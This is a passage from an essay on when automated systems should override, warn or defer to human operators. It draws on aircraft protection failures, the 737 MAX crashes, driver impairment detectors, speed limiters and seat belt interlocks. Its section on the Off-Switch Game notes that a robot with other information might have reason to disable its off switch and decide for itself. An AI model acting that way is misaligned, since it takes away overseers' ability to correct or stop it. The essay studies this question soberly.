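The flaw was in the part of the software meant to catch bad data, and Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests had all missed it. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down. Such a rare failure is a weak argument against stall protection in general, since a fair comparison would also count the stalls the protection prevented.

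### The A321 near Pamplona

On Qantas 72, two of the three units were working. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three vanes froze in position. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigator, gives the stuck reading as about 4.5°.

The reading did no harm at first. But the angle at which the protection activates gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster, and near Pamplona it fell to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at about 31,000 feet, the computers registered an angle above the threshold and pitched the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

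Nobody was hurt. The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no procedure for the problem in their handbook and exchanged messages with the airline's technicians. Nearly an hour after the descent began, they switched off one of the air data units, which disabled the protection and let them fly normally again.

By then the computers had rejected the only vane that was still working. They compared each reading with the average of all three. If two vanes freeze at angle *f* and the third gives the true angle *t*, the average is (2*f* + *t*)/3. The distances from that average are:

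true reading: ⅔ |*t* − *f*|  and  each frozen reading: ⅓ |*t* − *f*|

The working vane is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so it crosses the rejection threshold first. Checking how each reading changed over time might have revealed the fault, because the frozen vanes had shown almost constant angles for more than six minutes while the aircraft climbed, gained speed and turned.

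Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, and the European regulator made the procedure compulsory the next day. Airbus warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Airbus called the procedure provisional. It was a weak safeguard because it relied on pilots to recognise a rare fault while the aircraft was descending against their commands.

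### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS system relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. When the angle became high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the FAA (2020), this was meant to make the control column feel heavier as the pilot pulled towards a stall. When the sensor was faulty, MCAS took control from the pilot instead of just adding this friction.

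On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor had an error of 21°. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigator, MCAS trimmed the nose down, and the captain used a switch on the control wheel to trim it back up. When he released the switch, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later.

This happened more than 20 times in under seven minutes. The captain reversed most of the stabiliser's movement until he handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The stabiliser setting then fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. The first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the sea and all 189 people on board died.

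The previous crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and stopped it by switching off the stabiliser's electric trim. They didn't mention this in their report after landing. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training described MCAS.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to SKYbrary's summary of the investigation, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew seem to have used the cut-out switches. But by then, moving the stabiliser with the hand wheel would have taken too much force and time. The stabiliser later responded to electric commands, which suggests the crew had turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down one last time.

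The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the cause. The NTSB and the French investigator agreed that it had started the emergency but thought the crew's handling of trim and engine thrust had contributed. The NTSB argued that the existing procedures would have allowed the crew to recover. Even if that is right, two crews had failed to recover from similar faults within five months. Besides better training, the FAA required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly pilots carried out an emergency procedure.

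MCAS now uses both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. It can act only once each time the angle becomes high. Another limit lets the pilots hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The 21° difference on the Lion Air flight would have disabled the revised MCAS soon after the flaps came up.

When two sensors disagree, a system can detect the error but can't tell which sensor is wrong. European regulators therefore required a third source of angle-of-attack data, which runs as software on existing hardware, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*. A US law gives airlines three years to add it to their MAX aircraft once the FAA approves the 737 MAX 10, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. *FAA Certifies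 Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved it on 20 October 2026.

### Designing for a wrong prediction

Extra sensors help only if they are unlikely to fail together. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier flight near Perpignan on which two angle-of-attack vanes froze because water had entered both during the same wash. Two cameras behind one dirty windscreen can also fail together, but a camera and a radar are less likely to. Software can calculate the angle of attack without a vane, but the result is only as accurate as the measurements it uses.

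The machine should also check its data for contradictions. At one point on the Lion Air flight, an automatic voice warned of low airspeed while the captain's display showed 306 knots and air traffic control's radar showed a ground speed of 322 knots. The investigators of the Ethiopian crash recommended that Boeing add logic to check the minimum safe speed the aircraft calculates. Such checks can contain mistakes, as happened on Qantas 72, and they can't fix a badly chosen rule. In a landing accident at Bilbao, the protection's logic was wrong even though the sensors were right.

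An operator's strong resistance is a good reason for the machine to recheck its data, but it can't show whether the operator or the machine is wrong. On all four of these flights, the pilots correctly pulled back while the system pushed the nose down. The Colgan captain also pulled back against his stick pusher, but in his case that was a mistake.

The designer has to decide in advance whether the machine should act on data that are still in doubt after these checks or leave the operator in control. A press should stay still if its sensors can't confirm that the guard is closed. Aircraft systems more often leave the pilot in control, because a pilot can usually fly without the protection. For example, a fighter jet's ground collision system switches itself off when its data are in doubt.

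The revised MCAS continues with one sensor if the other has a detected electrical fault, since it is clear which reading to discard. If both sensors seem to be working but disagree, it switches off.

When a system stops intervening, the operator needs to know. The MAX had a message telling pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft didn't have. Boeing has since made the message standard, and a separate light stays on for the rest of the flight if MCAS shuts down.

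Leaving control to the operator also requires that the operator can take over in time. A pilot who loses MCAS can keep flying, but a driver who hasn't seen an obstacle 80 metres ahead can't react soon enough to stop. If the car's sensor readings conflict on whether the obstacle is real, leaving the decision to the driver is safe only if it isn't. The designer has to weigh the risk of hitting the obstacle against the risk of braking hard for nothing with another car close behind.

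## Judging why the command was given and how sure the machine must be

A prediction that a car will hit a wall doesn't show whether the driver meant to press the accelerator. If only the driver is at risk, the car should block an accidental press but has much less reason to block an informed choice. It has to use the driver's actions and the surroundings to estimate why the driver pressed the pedal, then decide whether that estimate is good enough to act on.

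### Telling a slip from a choice

The best clue to why a command was given is usually whether it fits anything the operator could want. Flooring the accelerator makes sense when joining a motorway, but hardly ever with a wall two metres ahead. Suppose drivers press the accelerator hard 100 million times, and 10,000 of those presses are slips. If a wall is close ahead in half of the slips and in 1 in 20,000 of the deliberate presses, then about 5,000 slips and 5,000 deliberate presses happen with a wall close ahead. With these illustrative numbers, detecting the wall raises the probability that a press is a slip from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2.

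The operator's earlier actions are also evidence of why the command was given. A driver who has been edging into a parking space and suddenly floors the accelerator has probably hit the wrong pedal. A slip is usually a single movement, so a worker who switches off an interlock, opens the guard and then presses start has almost certainly not slipped. That worker may still be mistaken, like the tanker driver who overrides a working probe.

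Persistence is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it seems, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press harder as the car speeds up. Actions that a mistake would not produce are better evidence, such as lifting the foot after a warning and then pressing the pedal again. Even these don't show whether the driver accepts the risk or wants to die.

### Five steps, applied to an overtaking driver

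Mirsky and Stone divide the judgement into five steps, which they illustrate with a robot that guides a blind person across a road. The steps also fit a car with a human driver. Suppose the car is 20 metres behind a lorry on a two-lane road, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The driver steers across the centre line and accelerates at 2 m/s². Another car is 300 metres away and approaching at 25 m/s.

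1. **Standing goals.** The car should keep its occupants and other road users safe.
2. **Immediate goal.** The driver wants to get past the lorry.
3. **The person's plan.** The driver intends to overtake now, before the other car arrives.
4. **Consistency check.** Passing the lorry and pulling in means gaining about 50 metres on it, which takes about 7 seconds. The two cars would meet after about 6 seconds, with the driver still beside the lorry, so the plan conflicts with the standing goal.
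5. **Mediation.** The car looks for another way to reach the immediate goal, such as waiting until the other car has passed. If the driver ignores a warning, the car cuts the power and brakes so that it can return to its lane.

Recognising the driver's plan is the hardest part. The driver may only want to look past the lorry, or may be steering round something in the road. Mirsky and Stone suggest that a robot unsure of someone's plan could interact with the person to find out. A guide robot can ask a question, but a car has little time to do so. The car can wait briefly, because after three seconds it has gained only 9 metres on the lorry and is still behind it. By then, a driver who only wanted to look will probably have pulled back in.

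Mirsky notes that most existing machines that take over from people in this way are vehicles. Navigation has clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensor data. In surgery or mental health care, people's goals are harder to model and feedback arrives late or rarely, which encourages designers to favour compliance.

In the road-crossing example, the robot overrides its handler once it is "certain enough" of the standing and immediate goals, but Mirsky and Stone give no numerical threshold for this certainty.

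### The threshold for overriding a command

A designer can calculate a number from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the command is dangerous, *L* the cost of obeying a truly dangerous command, and *K* the cost of wrongly overriding a safe one. Obeying has an expected cost of *pL*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*. Overriding is therefore better when:

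*pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*,  which rearranges to  *p* > *K*/(*K* + *L*)

If *L* is 100 and *K* is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. A machine that overrides at exactly this probability will be wrong about 19 times out of 20. That can still be the better policy if *L* and *K* are accurate, but *K* has to include everything that follows from a false intervention, such as operators getting so tired of needless refusals that they disable the device.

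The formula also assumes that overriding always prevents the harm and never causes any. Suppose instead that overriding has a probability *q* of killing someone, whether or not the command was dangerous. This adds *qL* to the cost of overriding, and the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*K* + *qL*)/(*K* + *L*)

| Chance that overriding itself kills | Probability of danger needed to override |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
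| 1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |

Refusing to start a parked car usually belongs near the top of this table, and stopping abruptly in a motorway lane belongs further down. The threshold is always higher than *q*, so overriding a command is never justified when the override is more likely to kill than the command.

A needless warning does less harm than a needless override, so the machine can warn on weaker evidence. If a needless warning counts as a loss of 0.1 and warnings prevent half the harm, warning is better than staying silent once *p* exceeds about 0.2%. The option to warn also raises the threshold for overriding, because an override must now do better than a warning. If the override itself carries no risk, the machine should comply silently when *p* is below 0.2%, warn when it is between 0.2% and about 9%, and override above that.

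The reason for the command affects *p*. When only the operator is at risk, a soft paternalist would override only a command that is both dangerous and not an informed choice. If a command has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous command has an 80% chance of being a slip, *p* is 8%, which is above the basic 5% threshold. If the chance of a slip is only 20%, *p* is 2%, and the machine should not override. When other people are at risk, *p* is the full 10%, whether or not the command is a slip.

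This calculation favors some ethical positions over others because it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the operator's loss of freedom. Conly could accept that, but Feinberg could not when the choice is informed and endangers only the person making it.

### When a robot should defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to let a person overrule it. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

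Suppose there is a 60% chance that a robot's action is worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 on average if the person always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, however confident the robot is.

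If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This is more than the 2 from acting only when *e* is below 40%, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only for someone who gets fewer than 5% of such decisions wrong. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is. The paper says it should not defer to a toddler travelling alone to preschool in an autonomous car, who should not have "a big red off switch".

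To represent human error, the paper uses a "noisily rational" person, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that this person allows an action worth *U* is:

1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. If *β* is 10, the person allows an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but allows one worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times. Startled pilots and panicking drivers don't fit this pattern, because they can make their worst mistakes when the stakes are highest, which is when a machine that relied on the formula would trust them most.

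Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a very simple kind of error and name other limits. The game has only one round, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person can refuse it, much as a driver can cancel a takeover. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models the reverse, in which the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about each feature of the outcome, such as speed or comfort, so it estimates this from the person's orders and chooses the action that best fits the estimate.

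"Should Robots Be Obedient?" considers a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders. It proves that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot has to disobey some orders to gain anything. An error-prone person has more to gain in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn what that person wants because their orders are weaker evidence of it.

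The result can fail when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features leaned towards obedience and still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose a car's model includes speed, comfort and distance from obstacles but cannot represent a fire behind the car. If the driver accelerates through smoke to escape the fire, the car will classify this as a mistake.

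Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether, based on its model, it would have obeyed each one if that had been its first. A robot using their preferred estimation method should nearly always obey a first order. If the checks show that it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying.

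A car's designers could run a similar check on recorded drives, since the car can't safely test its model by obeying ten possibly fatal commands. If the model would have rejected many commands that experienced drivers gave and that turned out well, it probably lacks a feature those drivers were considering.

Milli and colleagues advise designers to make robots lean towards obedience for now, because any model of human preferences will contain errors. This advice is less convincing for self-endangering commands. Most of their analysis assumes that each situation is independent of the one before, so no order can cause lasting harm. They also assume that people know what they want but sometimes choose badly, and they acknowledge that real people don't behave quite like this. Someone who presses start without knowing that a hand is in the press has a false belief about the world, and a robot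 won't correct that belief by learning more about their preferences.

### Why most alarms about a rare condition are false

A very accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose drivers start their cars 1,000,000 times, and alcohol has impaired the driver in 2,000 of those starts. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95% of the impaired drivers, and one with 99% specificity lets 99% of the sober drivers start. A detector with both will stop 1,900 impaired drivers and 9,980 sober ones, so only 16% of its stops are correct.

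The real share of impaired drivers may be lower. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety regulator, cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. That is about 560 impaired trips per million.

| Impaired drivers per million starts | Specificity | Impaired drivers stopped | Sober drivers stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
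|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 1,900 | 998 | 66% |
| 560 | 99% | 532 | 9,994 | 5% |
| 560 | 99.9% | 532 | 999 | 35% |

NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. The number would be higher by the agency's own figures, because 0.1% of 227 billion trips is 227 million.

A detector whose stops are correct 5% of the time would barely pass the basic threshold in the earlier example. But that example assigned every dangerous command a harm of 100, as if each one led to disaster, and most impaired trips end safely. NHTSA counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher, or roughly one for every 10,000 impaired trips. It estimates that these deaths cost society about $165 billion, or about $1,300 per impaired trip. These per-trip figures are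 rough because the trip and death counts come from different years, and the cost leaves out people who were injured but survived.

At 99% specificity and the lower rate of impairment, the detector stops about 19 sober drivers for each impaired one. On these figures, it is worth having only if the average false stop costs less than about $70. At 99.9% specificity, that limit rises to about $690. Many false stops would delay a driver by a few minutes, but a few could strand someone who needs to get to a hospital.

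A second test can reduce the number of sober drivers stopped. If everyone the detector stops takes another test of the same accuracy, and the errors are independent, that number falls from 9,980 to about 100 in the table's first row, while the number of impaired drivers stopped falls only from 1,900 to 1,805. But the errors may not be independent, because a drunk passenger's breath reaching the sensor could trigger both tests, much as one fault can freeze two vanes on an aircraft.

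### Alcohol interlocks and the US mandate

False stops also make up a smaller share of all stops when a device tests people who are more likely to be impaired. For example, US states use alcohol interlocks for people with drunk-driving convictions, who must give a breath sample before the car will start. If 20,000 of every million starts in this group involved impaired drivers, the detector with 99% specificity would stop 19,000 impaired drivers and 9,800 sober ones. About 66% of its stops would then be correct, with no improvement in the sensor.

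NHTSA considers interlocks proven to prevent drunk driving among convicted drivers. *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) cites figures from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) showing that interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts by impaired drivers to start their cars since 2006, including over 336,000 in 2025. At one death per 10,000 impaired trips, blocking 336,000 trips would prevent about 34 deaths. The true number could be higher if convicted drivers are more dangerous than average, or lower if many blocked attempts were repeat tries by the same people.

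Congress also wants to protect people from drunk drivers who have no convictions. The HALT Act, Section 24220 of a 2021 infrastructure law, directs NHTSA to require impairment detection in all new passenger cars. The technology must monitor how the person drives, measure their blood alcohol, or both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation. It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action by the people in the car, so an ordinary interlock would not qualify.

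The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. In January 2024 NHTSA published an early request for comments, called an advance notice, and received more than 3,000 comments. Its February 2026 report still gives no date for a rule. According to the report, no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is at or over the legal limit, and the error rate near that limit remains unacceptably high. Some states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but drivers have to direct a breath at these sensors.

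Supporters of the law want NHTSA to move faster. Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, pressed the agency to implement it fully, and MADD maintains in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that passive technology already exists. NHTSA agrees that some of the technology is promising but has found no commercially available system that is both passive and accurate. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the technology is ready. The base-rate calculation supports NHTSA's caution, because a prototype that works well in trials could still stop millions of sober drivers. But delay is dangerous too. NHTSA counted 11,904 alcohol-impaired-driving deaths in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

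Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie to cut off funding for the rule, according to Hoodline (2026). Some social media posts claimed that cars sold from 2027 would have switches that could turn off any vehicle at any time. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's (2026) *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* both rejected this claim in July 2026.

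The law's definition of the technology mentions neither remote control nor emergencies. Hoodline reports that critics' concerns include false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency. Those objections are much stronger than the claim about remote shutdown. A driver fleeing a fire may be sober when the detector wrongly stops the car, or may have been drinking and still be safer driving away than staying.

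The right response also depends on when the car detects the impairment. NHTSA expects that preventing or limiting movement would probably work before the car sets off, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. This risk raises *q* in the threshold formula, so evidence strong enough to keep a car parked may justify only a warning once it is on a motorway.

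### The sleeping driver in sunglasses

Many cars already have cameras that monitor the driver. NHTSA found that most of these systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, and few try to detect alcohol. The cameras can miss even a sleeping driver. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) describes a driver who slept while a Tesla drove itself along a Canadian mountain pass in its "Full Self-Driving" mode. The driver's sunglasses kept the monitoring from detecting this. There was no fatal crash.

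A camera that can't detect the driver's eyes provides no evidence that they are open. A system that raises an alarm only when it detects closed eyes will treat a sleeping driver in dark glasses as awake. When the eyes can't be detected, the system should record their state as unknown and use other evidence, such as head position and how long the driver has gone without touching the controls.

The car can also ask the driver to do something that requires being awake, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel. This takes an alert driver a second or two, so the car can ask even when sleep is unlikely. Suppose 1 in 1,000 drivers whose eyes the camera can't detect is asleep, and that 2% of alert drivers and all sleeping drivers miss a request. The chance that the driver is asleep is about 5% after one missed request and about 71% after two, if alert drivers miss the two requests independently.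 After the second miss, the car has strong reason to start slowing down and looking for a safe place to stop.

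## Warning the operator, adding delay and asking for confirmation

A machine that can't tell a slip from an informed choice can leave the decision with the operator and try to improve it. It can warn the operator, delay the command so that an impulse has time to pass, ask the operator to confirm the choice, or make it physically harder to carry out, for example by stiffening a pedal. None of these measures helps an operator who doesn't notice or understand them, or who has stopped paying attention.

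### What a warning has to do

A warning has to arrive while the operator can still act on it. For the driver in the earlier braking example, that meant at least 101 metres before the obstacle. The warning should also identify the danger and tell the operator what to do. Warnings must be right often enough for people to believe them.

The shaking column on the Colgan aircraft warned of a stall but gave no instruction to lower the nose. Ground-proximity warnings on airliners do better here because they include a spoken instruction to pull up.

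### How false warnings lose their effect

People who hear many false or unimportant alarms start to ignore them or switch them off. This is usually called alarm fatigue, and it affects both drivers and clinicians who use drug pumps.

Speed warnings in cars show how a system can pass its official test and still give many false alarms. Intelligent speed assistance finds the speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both, and responds when the driver exceeds it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) requires the system to identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that tests by the British safety body Thatcham Research found 91% accuracy by distance but only 74% at the points where the limit changed. The tests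 covered three cars and about 4,500 miles, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose a 100-mile drive has 20 changes of speed limit, and the car misreads five of them for 1.8 miles each. It shows the wrong limit for 9 miles, so it is 91% accurate by distance, but it has misread a quarter of the changes. When it reads a limit as lower than it is, it may warn a driver who is travelling at a legal speed, and drivers who never speed will hear only false warnings.

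Drivers do switch off systems they don't trust. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a study for the international motoring federation FIA, drew on almost 13,500 survey responses from European drivers. It found that 30.7% switched off lane-keeping assistance, which had an average trust score of 2.80, while 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and scored 3.76. Drivers complained that lane keeping was imprecise and intervened badly.

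Trust probably doesn't explain the whole gap. New cars in the EU must have lane keeping, whereas adaptive cruise control is an optional comfort feature that drivers turn on when they want it. Still, Danish drivers complained less about interventions and also switched lane keeping off less often.

### The seat belt interlock of 1974

American carmakers and regulators tried a much firmer response to unfastened seat belts in the 1970s. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers had silenced the early belt reminders by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat or knotting it so that it stayed out of its reel. NHTSA therefore required an interlock on all 1974-model passenger cars, starting on 15 August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches.

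Congress received many angry letters and abolished the requirement in October 1974. The same law stopped NHTSA from requiring a belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. In *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments*, President Ford (1974) noted that more than 56,000 people had died on American highways the year before, and presented the law as a way to reduce deaths.

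The interlock inconvenienced drivers far more often than it protected them, because nearly all unbelted trips end safely. It prevented an unbelted driver from starting the car whether they were moving it a few metres up a driveway or about to join a motorway. It also acted much earlier than it needed to, because a driver can fasten a belt after starting the engine and still have it on before any likely crash.

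Congress relaxed the ban in 2012. Under *Title 49, §30124* of the U.S. Code, NHTSA still can't require an interlock, but carmakers may now use one to comply with some safety standards. General Motors later offered some 2015 fleet vehicles with an interlock that kept the gear selector in "park" until the driver and front passenger buckled up, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, expected such interlocks to work better than reminders. Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, recruited 49 drivers who sometimes didn't wear a seat belt and had recently been cited for it. Each drove two cars for a week, and the researchers combined the results with those of an earlier study.

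| System | Increase in belt use over an intermittent reminder |
|---|---|
| Interlock on the gear selector | 16% |
| BMW reminder that sounds for 100 seconds | 30–34% |
| Subaru reminder that sounds indefinitely | 30–34% |
| Interlock that keeps the car below 15 mph | 30–34% |

These figures come from the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019), in which Kidd explains that many people forget to buckle up. This is a slip, as described earlier, and a reminder that keeps sounding is enough to correct it. The BMW reminder lasted more than twelve times as long as the buzzer that NHTSA could require after 1974.

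The researchers calculated that a 34% increase in belt use across all US vehicles would save 1,489 lives a year, assuming the increase lasted longer than a week and extended to people unlike the volunteers. Committed non-users are a particular problem, because they can fasten the belt behind their back. According to IIHS, about 92% of front-seat occupants wore belts in 2022, but only half of those killed in the front seats did.

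### Speed assistance in Europe

The EU has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers can choose a sound, a vibrating pedal, a pedal that pushes back, or a speed control function that holds the car at the limit. The driver can override any of them, and can override speed control just by pressing harder on the accelerator.

In a car with audible speed warnings, driving at a steady 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone triggers a flashing visual warning within 1.5 seconds and a sound after three. At 52 km/h, the sound can be delayed for six seconds. The sound must stop after five seconds, even if the driver is still speeding, "in order to minimise driver annoyance". The car need not sound it again until something changes, such as the driver slowing below the limit and then exceeding it again, so someone could drive at 65 km/h for ten minutes and hear only five seconds of warning.

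The seat belt results suggest that such a short warning will do little, but a longer one would be hard to justify while cars misread so many speed limit signs. A belt sensor, by contrast, is rarely wrong, and the driver can easily check it. A reasonable compromise would be to sound longer warnings only when the camera and the map agree on the limit.

Drivers can also switch the system off, although it comes back on when they restart the car. The road safety group ETSC, in its *Response to draft Commission Delegated Regulation on ISA*, cited a carmakers' survey in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with audible warnings. ETSC wanted to allow only speed control and pedals that push back. The survey predicted behaviour before the rules took effect, so it is weak evidence of what drivers do now. The regulation requires carmakers to report how much people drive with the system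 on, off and overridden.

The rules on speed assistance may become stricter. Petrík (2026) reports in *Pípanie bola len predohra* that the European Commission is considering a new generation of systems that could cut engine power, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

### What happened in New York's city vehicles

New York City has tested a firmer system on about 500 of its vehicles. Once a vehicle exceeds the speed limit by a set margin, which was 11 mph for most of the trial, the system stops it from accelerating but doesn't apply the brakes. Drivers can't switch it off, but they can press a button that lifts the restriction for 15 seconds, for example to join a fast road.

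*New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones that had no device. It counted only the time when a vehicle was travelling fast enough that its driver could have chosen to speed.

| Share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with the device | 3.17% | 1.14% |
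| Vehicles without it | 3.13% | 3.43% |

That is a 64% reduction for the vehicles with the device. Speeding by smaller amounts did not change, which is strong evidence that the device caused the improvement. If drivers had become more careful because their employer was watching, they would probably have reduced minor speeding too. But the margin was large for slow streets, where a driver could still do 36 mph in a 25 mph zone. On London buses held closer to the limit, the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.91% to 0.95% on one route and from 17.77% to 3.32% on another.

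Drivers of the first 50 cars in New York's speed governor pilot used the override hundreds of times in four months, according to Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). Even 999 presses would average about 20 per car, or little more than one a week. Yahoodik and colleagues don't report how often drivers pressed the button or why. Some presses were probably legitimate, because the device sometimes confused a main road with a slower one beside or beneath it until managers corrected the map.

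In October 2025 the city announced that it would make the technology standard on more than 7,000 vehicles, according to Government Fleet. Private drivers may be harder to persuade. In its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), IIHS cites a US survey in which more than 60% of drivers said they would accept a warning, but only about half would accept a system that slowed the car.

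### Compulsory limiters for dangerous drivers

Some US states are now making speed limiters compulsory for drivers with bad records. Virginia's law was the first to take effect, on 1 July 2026. *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026) reports that judges may order a device for drivers convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding. An earlier Insurance Journal article, *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025), described the order as mandatory for reckless drivers caught above 100 mph.

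WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor and an alarm sounded, but the car stayed at the 25 mph limit. Tampering with the speed-limiting device can bring up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine.

Washington, D.C., Maryland and Washington state have passed similar laws, though Washington state's may not take effect until 2029. The state's law followed a crash in which a 19-year-old driver killed four people. Fortune reports that the law probably would not have covered him before that crash, because he had received no speeding ticket in his two earlier crashes.

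Like alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers, these limiters miss dangerous drivers whom the police haven't caught. Still, New York's results offer some support for them. In 130 city vehicles with a history of speeding, the share of time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%, although the researchers had only a month of data after installation. Those drivers were using their employer's vehicles, whereas a convicted driver may be able to borrow a car without a limiter.

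### Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303

On 22 May 2020, an Airbus A320 approached Karachi far too high. At 15 nautical miles from touchdown, it was at about 9,000 feet instead of 3,000. The crew had lowered the landing gear but raised it again about five miles out, according to AviationSource News' *Final report on PIA A320 crash in Karachi released*. A controller offered a circling turn to lose height, but the captain declined.

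The crew continued despite terrain and ground-proximity warnings, and despite configuration warnings that the aircraft was not set up for landing. The aircraft touched down with its landing gear up and slid on its engines for almost 700 metres before the crew took off again. Both engines soon failed because they had lost their oil. The aircraft crashed into a residential district, and two of the 99 people on board survived.

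*Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (2023), the official report by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan, lists the crew's failure to follow procedures and controllers' instructions among the primary causes (as reproduced in Aviazione Civile's *Incidente aereo in Pakistan*). The warnings were correct and came early enough for the crew to abandon the approach. The pilots had been absorbed in a conversation about Covid-19, according to The Express Tribune (2024).

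The captain's history offers another explanation. The Friday Times' *2020 PIA Crash In Karachi Was Due To Pilot Error* reports that his flights over the previous 12 months had set off many alerts, including ground-proximity warnings. He had continued several unstable approaches and had never broken one off to try again. He could have learned from each safe landing to ignore the warnings, even if they were all correct. Alarm fatigue can therefore come from correct warnings as well as false ones.

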